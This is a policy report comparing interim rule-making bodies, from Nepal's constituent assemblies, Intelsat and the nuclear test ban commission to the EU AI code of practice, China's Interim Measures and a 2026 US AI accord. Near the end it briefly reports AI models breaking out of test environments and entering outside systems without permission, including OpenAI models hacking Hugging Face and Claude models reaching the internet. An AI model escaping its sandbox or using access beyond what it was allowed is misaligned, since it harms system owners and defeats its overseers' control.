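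Whether drafters should meet in public is a harder question. The Philadelphia delegates kept their debates secret, and James Madison, one of the most influential, later said they would never have adopted any constitution if the debates had been public. In private, members could change their minds without embarrassment, and some did. Elster has found no member of the French assembly who publicly announced a change of opinion, though he admits he may have missed some in more than twenty thousand pages of records. Most French members read out speeches written beforehand with the galleries and newspapers in mind. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes and circulated their opponents' names in Paris. Elster thinks the resulting fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber.

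But privacy makes selfish bargains easier, because members don't have to defend them as good for the country. Four Philadelphia delegates worked hard for terms that would benefit their own investments, and Elster suspects that an audience would have made some of them more careful. He recommends that committees negotiate in private and the full assembly debate in public. He thinks Spain came closer to the right balance in 1978 than either eighteenth-century assembly did. Its drafters kept committee proceedings secret and let parties submit only individual provisions, not whole constitutions, which made it harder for any party to commit itself to a complete plan.

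### Nepal's two assemblies

Nepal's voters elected a 601-member Constituent Assembly in 2008, after an uprising against the monarchy and a peace deal with Maoist rebels. It had two years to write a constitution, but the deadline was extended four times. The assembly also served as parliament (Khalid, 2012, *Nepal's unfinished revolution*, Al Jazeera), so the same members chose and removed governments.

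Eleven committees submitted draft reports on different parts of the constitution, but the assembly had no complete text by its deadline of 28 May 2010. IDSA's *Nepal*, an account from an Indian defence think tank, records that the assembly gained a year in May 2010, three months in May 2011, three more that August and a final six in November, which together doubled its original term.

Meanwhile the parties were fighting over who would govern. According to UNHCR's timeline *Nepal*, the prime minister resigned under Maoist pressure in June 2010, a month after the first extension, and stayed on as caretaker for seven months. His successor took office in February 2011 and agreed to leave by 13 August if the drafting made no progress. He resigned on 14 August. By then the parties were bargaining over the constitution and the cabinet together, the kind of distraction Elster warns about.

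The Supreme Court had trouble enforcing the deadline. On 25 May 2011 it ruled that the first extension had been unconstitutional, and four days later the assembly extended its term again. Kiruppalini (2012) writes in *Nepal's Constitutional Crisis* that the court accepted a fourth extension that November, with 27 May 2012 as the final date.

As that date approached, the government introduced a bill to amend the interim constitution to give the assembly three more months. The Maoists and a front of parties from the southern plains supported it, while their coalition partners, the Nepali Congress and the Unified Marxist-Leninists, opposed it. ASD's *The Supreme Court stays extension of the Constituent Assembly* reports that opponents went to court and Congress withdrew its ministers. This time the judges blocked the extension, with only days left and the text unfinished (Parajuli, *Dispute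 between Maoists and Supreme Court leaves Nepal without Constitution*).

The main unresolved question was federalism. *Political Picture after Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly* (KC and Pathak, 2012) explains that the parties had agreed to create federal states but disagreed about their names, number and borders. The Maoists and the plains parties wanted to name each state after a single ethnic group, while the other two large parties wanted names that reflected several.

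Prime Minister Baburam Bhattarai dissolved the assembly on 27 May 2012 and called an election for November, according to I-CONnect's *Nepal's Constitutional Future* (2012). The assembly was also the parliament, so Nepal lost both at once. Asia Foundation's *Nepal's Constitutional Transition and Uncertain Political Future* (2012) noted that the parties could no longer legally remove the prime minister without an election, and that the ceremonial president could do little to help.

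Because Nepal's assembly was also its legislature, the court could not end the drafters' term without closing the legislature. Elster's argument leaves out this drawback of the double role. The judges may well have accepted the fourth extension to avoid closing the legislature, although the parties' promises to finish soon could explain it too. Nepal also lacked a default rule like those of France and South Africa.

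The election finally took place in November 2013, and the second assembly adopted a constitution in September 2015. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* cites this constitution as a case in which most of the real bargaining took place outside the assembly. Leaders of the main parties had struck the central deal among themselves in June 2015, two months after a devastating earthquake.

The second assembly also doubled as parliament, yet it produced a constitution less than two years after its election, so the double role can't fully explain the first assembly's failure. Federalism would have been difficult for any group of drafters, and the leaders settled only after a disaster made further delay look worse. But combining the roles gave the parties more to fight over, and it meant that enforcing the deadline would have serious consequences.

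### What the statistics show

Individual cases can't show how often drafters favour their own institution, and Elster calls the historical evidence "mostly anecdotal". Ginsburg and colleagues tried to measure it. They sorted 411 constitutions by the body that led the process, then checked each text for 21 provisions that give power to the legislature. Scores ranged from 0 for a constitution with none of the provisions to 1 for a constitution with all of them. If drafters commonly favoured their own institution, sitting legislatures should have produced the highest scores, special assemblies lower ones and executives the lowest.

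| Who led the process | Constitutions | Average score for legislative power |
|---|---|---|
| Special assembly that then disbanded | 103 | 0.38 |
| Special assembly that became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Sitting legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

Sitting legislatures and special assemblies both included about eight of the 21 provisions on average, and the small gap between them could easily be due to chance. Executives included about six, and that difference is statistically significant. Both results held when Ginsburg and colleagues allowed for the date of each constitution.

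Ginsburg and colleagues also considered whether countries' political traditions could have biased their results. A country that already likes strong parliaments will probably let its parliament draft, and will probably write a constitution with a strong parliament whoever drafts it. This would make legislatures look more self-serving than they are. Legislatures still didn't score higher, so the researchers regard the result as fairly strong evidence in their favour.

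The test has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Members of a special assembly may expect to sit in the next legislature, as the French deputies did before May 1791. If so, both groups were writing rules for a body they expected to sit in, and similar scores would not prove that either was impartial. The special assemblies that turned themselves into legislatures did have the highest average score, but there were only 26 of them and the difference is small. The scores also measure only what is written in a constitution, not what happens in practice.

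In 2026 Schnelle returned to the question with his 711 cases, which cover every constitution-making process in independent states from 1789 to 2024. He detects self-dealing, but also finds that special assemblies and legislatures both seem to aim to restrain the executive, which fits the earlier scores well.

Schnelle also found that constitutions written by special assemblies tend to be better enforced in the long run but do not generally last longer. These patterns hold when he changes his measures and statistical models. He makes no causal claim, and the better enforcement may have another explanation. A country that can organise a separate election and run two bodies side by side may already have stronger courts and parties, which would help to enforce a constitution whoever wrote it.

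### When special assemblies serve the powerful

The usual advice can also backfire. In *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, Partlett (2016) examined 21 post-communist countries in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. He found that special assemblies and referendums often helped leaders with a temporary majority. These leaders claimed a mandate directly from the people, used it to bypass opponents in parliament, and wrote rules that entrenched their own power and weakened individual rights. His main examples of referendums used this way are Belarus and Armenia.

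In the countries that Partlett considers most successful, legislatures inherited from communist rule drafted the constitution after competitive elections had renewed them. The parties had to bargain, so no single faction could dictate the text, and voters often approved the result in a referendum. Partlett describes Poland's constitution as negotiated in this way.

Partlett's evidence has a problem similar to Schnelle's. A president strong enough to bypass parliament would probably have dominated any process, and countries with competitive parliaments had better prospects from the start. Some also hoped to join the European Union and changed their drafts on the advice of European bodies. Still, the danger he describes doesn't depend on the statistics. A parliament contains opponents who can object and sometimes block a text. A leader who moves the drafting to a new body, and controls how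 its members are chosen, may be able to leave them out.

Elster worries about a legislature that writes rules for itself, while Partlett worries about a leader who writes rules without a legislature. Both risks are real, but the second appears larger in the statistics. Who drafts a constitution seems to affect how it divides power, especially between the executive and the other branches. But a separate assembly doesn't guarantee a better constitution, and if one faction controls it, an ordinary parliament may be safer.

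Who sits in the drafting body may matter more than whether it is separate. Another study by Schnelle finds that governments comply better with constitutions that rival parties made together, and that mass public participation is no substitute for this.

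## Two international interim bodies: Intelsat and the nuclear test ban commission

States sometimes set up a temporary body to start work before they can agree on a permanent organisation. No electorate can replace its members if they miss a deadline, so whether and when it ends depends on what the founding states wrote into their agreement. Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, began under interim agreements in 1964 and had a permanent charter in force by 1973. The commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty to take effect has been a temporary body since 1996.

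### A satellite system with one dominant member

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, followed in February 1963. Its anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978), describes it as a privately owned company with a mandate to build a global system with other countries. The American president appointed three of its 15 directors.

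Intelsat's interim agreements of August 1964 listed 19 founding states, most of them in Western Europe. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Americans preferred a small group because it could agree faster, and that they expected developing countries to accept the terms later. In return for a quick deal that favoured them, the Americans promised to renegotiate it.

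Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Estimates of international telephone traffic determined the first quotas. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. The founders expected the system to cost $200 million, so Comsat, which held the American quota, had to contribute $122 million.

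The larger members, and smaller ones that had pooled their quotas, ran the system through a committee. The committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could pass them alone as long as enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget and the charges to users, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, which at the start meant 73.5 per cent. The other members together had 39 per cent, so they could not pass these decisions without Comsat, but Comsat also needed about a third of their votes.

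The European members together held 30.5 per cent and could block a decision of this kind if they stayed united, because Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5 per cent to Comsat's share. But for decisions needed to get the first global system running, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Comsat could then meet it with the support of those three countries, so the Europeans could delay the system but not stop it. According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because members could predict how a vote would end.

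The founders also protected the American majority against newcomers. When a new state joined, the existing quotas shrank proportionally, but newcomers together could take no more than 17 per cent. The United States would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of its original 61 per cent quota, or about 50.6 per cent of the votes, however many countries joined.

Comsat also managed the system. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most of the contractors and signed the contracts. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, and it set Comsat's fee under the 12.5-point rule, so Comsat could not vote itself a payment without support from other members. But Comsat still had the largest vote on the committee that supervised it.

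### The duty to renegotiate

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The American government then had three months to convene a conference. The members also committed to seeking a permanent agreement that could take effect by 1 January 1970.

This gave the interim committee the first say in what would replace it, so it could easily have favored its own interests. The founders limited this risk by requiring its report to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion". They also required the permanent agreement to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money that Intelsat's members had already invested, and let all of them help set general policy. South Africa's negotiators later did much the same with their 34 principles, but no court could enforce the Intelsat conditions.

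The 1970 date was only a target. The interim agreement would stay in force until a permanent one replaced it, so a member that liked its terms could gain by stalling, and the United States did like them. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American government briefing paper, summarises proposals from October 1967 that would have kept Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and given an assembly of all members a minor role.

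The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later chaired the American delegation, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the delegation's first chairman, Leonard Marks, had hoped to finish in a single meeting. The talks took 27 months. A preparatory committee spent 1969 narrowing down the rival proposals, and in 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise that a working group turned into a draft. Members agreed on the text in May 1971. In December 1972, Nixon announced in *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* (1972) that enough members had ratified it. It took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

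Comsat staff sat on the American delegation. One of them, Richard Colino, was Intelsat's director general by 1985, fourteen years after the talks. This doesn't show that he negotiated with the job in mind, but extending IFIT's suggested promise not to take office afterwards to drafters would address careers like his.

### Before and after

| | Interim agreements of 1964 | Permanent agreement of 1973 |
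|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61.0 per cent at first, with a floor of about 50.6 | 40 per cent at most |
| Member states | 19 founders, rising to 69 by 1969 | 79 at the end of the talks, 110 by 1985 |
| Highest body | Committee, with votes by quota | Assembly, with one vote for each state |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until early 1979, then an international staff |

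A new board of governors ran the system and weighted votes by each member's use of it, up to the 40 per cent limit. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) required major decisions to have the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the roughly 20 governors, whatever their weights. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could block the first route alone, but not the second. The United States had therefore lost its guaranteed veto, though it could still block a proposal with three allies.

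The change of management followed a much stricter timetable than the talks had. Comsat stayed on as manager under a contract that would end six years after the agreement took effect. Within four years, the board had to commission reports from at least three management consultants in different parts of the world and recommend a permanent structure. The assembly had to adopt one within five years. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and then supervise Comsat for the last two years of its contract. This overlap gave the international staff time to learn the work before they became responsible for all of it.

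### Why the United States gave way

Washburn credited Comsat's "forward-looking management", which he said had seen that the organisation would have to change as more countries built ground stations and joined. He was not a neutral witness, since he had negotiated for the American side and had bought Comsat shares for his daughter when the company began. But the membership figures support his account. By 1969 about 50 of the 69 members had joined after the founders wrote the rules, and those rules meant that the newer members together could never have more than 17 per cent of the votes.

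The United States also had reasons to care what those members thought. It had chosen an international system largely to win influence in developing countries at the Soviet Union's expense, and a network that looked like American property would have hurt that effort. It needed other governments to build ground stations or allow them to be built. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and by then European countries were planning their own communications satellite. In 1964 they had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

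The duty to renegotiate probably affected the final terms less than these interests did. But it fixed when the talks would start and who had to call them, so the other members did not have to persuade the United States to reopen a deal that suited it.

The United States kept the largest vote and the headquarters in Washington, and Comsat stayed on as manager for six more years. After that, the director general had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", which gave Comsat a good chance of winning more of it.

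Another concession later helped the Americans. They had wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the right to build regional ones. The compromise let states set up separate systems for international traffic after consulting the assembly. The assembly could warn of "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but its recommendations were not binding. By 1985 the American regulator had approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead with them even if the assembly objected.

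### A commission that waits for 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, but the talks ended in August 1996 without reaching it. *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes how the UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September.

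The vote bypassed India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty gave India and 43 other states a veto over its entry into force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44, which are named in an annex, have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time.

The test ban treaty's signatories founded a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996. It publishes under the name of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which will not formally exist until the treaty is in force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the commission's two main tasks as getting the treaty's monitoring system ready and persuading more states to sign and ratify. All the signatories sit on the commission, and a secretariat in Vienna does the daily work. Unlike a provisional government, the commission cannot issue decrees, so it cannot order a state to stop testing.

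The test ban commission has nevertheless built most of the monitoring network. Seismic stations pick up shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and shares the results with states. The full plan has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

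States that have not ratified the treaty take part in this work. In 2025 the commission certified a new station in China and renewed the certification of one in the United States. But the commission's legal position is weaker than that of a permanent organisation would be. Only 42 of the 89 host countries have an agreement in force with it on matters such as maintenance and exemption from customs duties.

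### The commission's position in 2026

CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced the treaty's 179th ratification in July. By October the treaty had 188 signatures, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Nine of the 44 ratifications required for it to take effect were still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is further from taking effect than it was a few years ago.

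Kimball, whose association campaigns for the treaty, calls it one of the most successful agreements of its kind. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, and since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed, have openly tested. The treaty and its commission are not the only cause of this decline, because the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. But a state considering a test knows that hundreds of monitoring stations are likely to detect anything but a very small one.

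The commission's temporary status matters most for very small explosions. The treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but only once it is in force. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Kimball says the monitoring data are inconclusive, and the commission has no right to send inspectors. It planned a large exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014, to practise inspections.

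The dispute has made a return to testing more likely. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia has made a similar threat and that both Russia and China deny testing.

The commission is also short of money. Much of the equipment is ageing, and the secretariat says it cannot keep running machines past their useful life. The signatories nevertheless gave it no budget increase for 2026–27, not even for inflation. In August, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring.

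### Leaving by a date or by a condition

Intelsat's founders set a date by which they had to begin replacing their interim arrangements. They began talks on time and reached an agreement, but finished three years later than planned. The test ban treaty sets no date and enters into force only when all 44 required states have ratified it. Its signatories meet regularly to press for the missing ratifications, and held their fourteenth such conference in 2025, but they cannot waive any of these ratifications.

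The number of states that must consent matters as much as the date. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect once two-thirds of the members accepted it. Washburn found France among the most difficult countries to deal with throughout the talks, but France could not have held up the agreement by itself. Any of the 44 states can hold up the test ban, and some have an incentive to do so, because a state that has signed but not ratified has a seat on the commission and access to the monitoring data without having to admit inspectors.

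The argument for the condition was serious, because no nuclear power wanted to give up testing for good while its rivals could still test. If the drafters had required only 35 of the 44 ratifications, the treaty would be in force today, and inspectors could visit the states that had accepted it. But the treaty would bind mostly countries that were never likely to test, and inspectors still could not visit China's test site at Lop Nur, because China has not ratified.

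The two subjects also differ too much for the comparison to prove that fixed dates work better. Intelsat offered its members telephone lines and a return on their investment, and the United States could share control without giving up anything vital to its security. A duty to hold a conference by 2000 would not have changed the minds of the senators who rejected the test ban in 1999, but it could have let the signatories reconsider the list of 44 states and decide whether a treaty among willing states was better than waiting. They would now need a new agreement to change the list, because the amendment procedure applies only once the treaty is in force.

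## Stopgap AI rules in the European Union and China

The European Union and China have both adopted AI rules to serve until permanent ones are ready. Both had a government and a legislature at the time. The EU's stopgap is a voluntary code that fills in the detail of a permanent law, while China's is a set of binding agency rules with no general AI law behind it.

### A code to use until standards exist

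The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used in training. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements.

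Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Act's text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, a company that follows a suitable standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume that it complies unless they can show otherwise. But standards take years to write, and until one exists, developers can rely on a code of practice. Following the code helps a company to show that it complies, but doesn't give it this presumption.

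Article 56 of the Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finished by 2 August, or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself and impose them through an implementing act. An implementing act, the closest thing to a decree in this part of the Act, is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of national governments.

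In France and South Africa, drafters who missed their deadline would have faced an election. Under the AI Act, the companies taking part would have lost much of their influence over the rules if the code wasn't finished, so they had a reason to help finish it. They also had little to gain by stalling, because their duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025 whether or not a code existed. But the default rule was weaker than the French one in one respect, because the Commission "may" impose common rules but doesn't have to.

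### Who wrote the code

The AI Office ran the process, although it would later enforce the rules. It chose 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. The chairs were unpaid, and most had a background in computer science or AI governance. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and invited comments on each. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

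The chairs did not need the participants to agree, and there was no vote. But the chairs could not bring the code into effect themselves. Companies had to sign it, and the AI Office and a board of member states had to find it adequate. Both found it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties began. The quick approval suggests that the chairs had already taken account of what the Commission and the larger companies would accept. National governments had little influence on the text, partly because most had not yet set up their own AI authorities.

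The chairs had no seats on a future regulator to protect, so they had less to gain from the text than the harbour commissioners in the earlier example. The AI Office had more at stake. It gave the chairs legal advice throughout, and it alone wrote the template for the summary of training content, although the Act had listed that summary among the subjects for the code. Every developer must use the template, including those that refuse to sign the code.

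### Complaints about the companies' access

Model developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants could send written comments and attend four plenary meetings, where only a few of them had time to speak. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among these companies. The European Writers' Council, an authors' federation that took part, also called the procedure flawed and said it favoured the industry (*EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures*, 2025).

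Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that the same two groups were also taking a case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The groups alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was ending.

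The chairs' separate meetings with developers are partly defensible. The Act lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and researchers may "support the process". Only developers carry the duties, and they know the most about their models. The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked. But these reasons better explain why the chairs needed to hear from the companies than why they needed to do so separately.

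The companies did not get everything they wanted either. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The American government wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the CCIA, an industry association, as saying the final text still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that a text is balanced, since each side has a reason to complain whatever the text says.

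A better test is whether the code follows the Act, and on one point it may not. The Act requires developers to keep information about the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly allows exemptions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the complaint is right, appointed experts relaxed a duty that an elected parliament had helped write.

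### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, but Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, which did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

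Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice are still bound by the Act. They have to show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means", and may receive more requests for information. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is overstated, since Meta was able to refuse. But more lenient treatment gives companies a strong reason to sign, so the code is less voluntary in practice than in law.

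For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the duties on model developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Days before these powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising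 general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office now expected companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply, and it sent extra questions to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission is also preparing for long investigations. It normally has five years to impose a fine. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

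### Late standards and the amendments of 2026

The standards that should replace the code are a long way off. Months after the code came out, the Commission had not asked the standards organisations to write one for general-purpose models. They had started on standards for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but that work was also late. In September 2025 the Ombudsman began an inquiry after an organisation complained, as others had about the code, of secrecy and imbalance in the groups writing the standards, according to MLex's *EU's AI standards development process under probe by ombudswoman* (2025). Replacing the code with a standard would therefore not necessarily reduce the industry's influence.

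In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The *Digital Omnibus* gives late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as reasons for the delay. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point.

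The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Having a code ready probably helped, because companies could not say they had no guidance. The code can't be the whole explanation, since the AI Office enforces those duties itself and did not have to wait for 27 governments to set up authorities. Still, the comparison suggests that a stopgap can keep a permanent law on schedule when the detailed rules are late.

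The amendments also ended the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That might have made the code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had refused to sign. The legislators removed the power because they considered it unnecessary for a document with such limited legal effect. The change protects Meta's choice not to sign and stops the Commission from turning a temporary text by 13 experts into something close to a permanent rule.

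The default rule in Article 56 is unchanged, though its meaning is now less certain. A code was finished by 2 August 2025, so the part about a missed deadline no longer matters. But the Commission must keep reviewing whether codes work, and it could arguably still impose common rules if it found this one inadequate. It would then be judging the code and writing its replacement, which gives it some reason to judge harshly. So far it has shown no sign of wanting to use the power.

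The code has no end date. It will stay in use until a suitable standard exists, and the experts expected updates at least every two years. Like the test ban commission, it will last until a condition is met, which may take a long time, though no single country can veto a standard the way any of the 44 states can hold up the test ban treaty.

### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, almost a year before the EU's Act. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The others included the ministries of education, science, industry and public security.

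The Measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, protect users' personal information and label certain generated content. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power or national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. A service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. The authorities have used this requirement to decide which chatbots may open to the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the CAC's filing process.

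The agencies published a draft in April 2023 and gave the public a month to comment. The final text was less strict. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version calls for effective measures to improve the data. The agencies also exempted research and internal business tools that the public cannot use, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced banned content.

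The Measures have no end date and set no deadline for a law to replace them. Interim rules in China can last for decades. The country's interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026.

China seemed closer to a general AI law in 2023 than in 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and Chinese scholars published model texts. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. China entered 2026 without a general law. It amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, to add an article on AI, but the article mostly sets broad aims, such as supporting research and strengthening safety supervision.

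The agencies have issued further rules based on the Measures. A national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect in November 2025. It specifies how companies must test their training data and their models' answers, including how often a model must refuse questions it should not answer. Chinese companies thus have a detailed standard but no general law, the reverse of the situation for European developers of general-purpose models.

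### How the two compare

| | EU code of practice | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The AI Act, passed by the EU's legislature | Existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information |
| Limits | Voluntary; cannot change the duties in the Act | Binding; must not conflict with higher laws |
| Drafters | 13 independent experts, working with the AI Office | The CAC and six other government bodies |
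| Deadline and default | May 2025; the Commission could impose common rules from August | None |
| Approval | The AI Office and a board of member states; companies choose whether to sign | None outside the issuing bodies |
| Fate so far | In use until a standard replaces it | In force, with more rules added |

The risk of self-dealing is greater in China, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the drafting of rules that it also administers. The registration requirement gives it much influence over which products reach the public, and a new law might move some of that power to another agency. The CAC therefore has a reason to prefer the present arrangement, but that doesn't show it has blocked a law. China's leaders may want rules they can revise as the industry changes, and agency rules are easier to revise than a statute. They may also want to avoid slowing companies that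 compete with American ones.

The biggest difference from the provisional governments in Iraq and Bangladesh is that the interim rule-makers in the EU and China work under a permanent authority. The European Parliament and Council showed in July 2026 that they could change the system while the code was in use. In China, the State Council can alter or annul the agencies' rules, and the national legislature can replace them with a law. An interim AI authority set up this way would be easier to correct than Bremer's administration was, because a legislature could overrule it at any time.

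That protection depends on how independent the higher body is. The European Parliament has opposing parties and can refuse what the Commission proposes. China's legislature and the CAC both answer to the Communist Party, and the CAC is also the office of a Party commission, so a legislator who thought the Measures should end would have little chance of forcing a decision. A permanent government can also more easily put off replacing a temporary rule. Iraq and Bangladesh needed elections before they could have an ordinary parliament again, whereas the EU and China can govern normally for years with a temporary AI rule in place.

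## The United States in 2026: a temporary AI task force and a voluntary accord

In the autumn of 2026, the president of the United States and six companies agreed on a two-page accord, and a temporary task force followed. The country has no general AI law like the EU's or binding interim rules like China's. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to write their first standards, so they will probably finish before the new Congress has drafted a bill.

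### The accord and the executive order of 29 September

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into other people's computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

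On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The September reports named xAI, but the White House now lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies.

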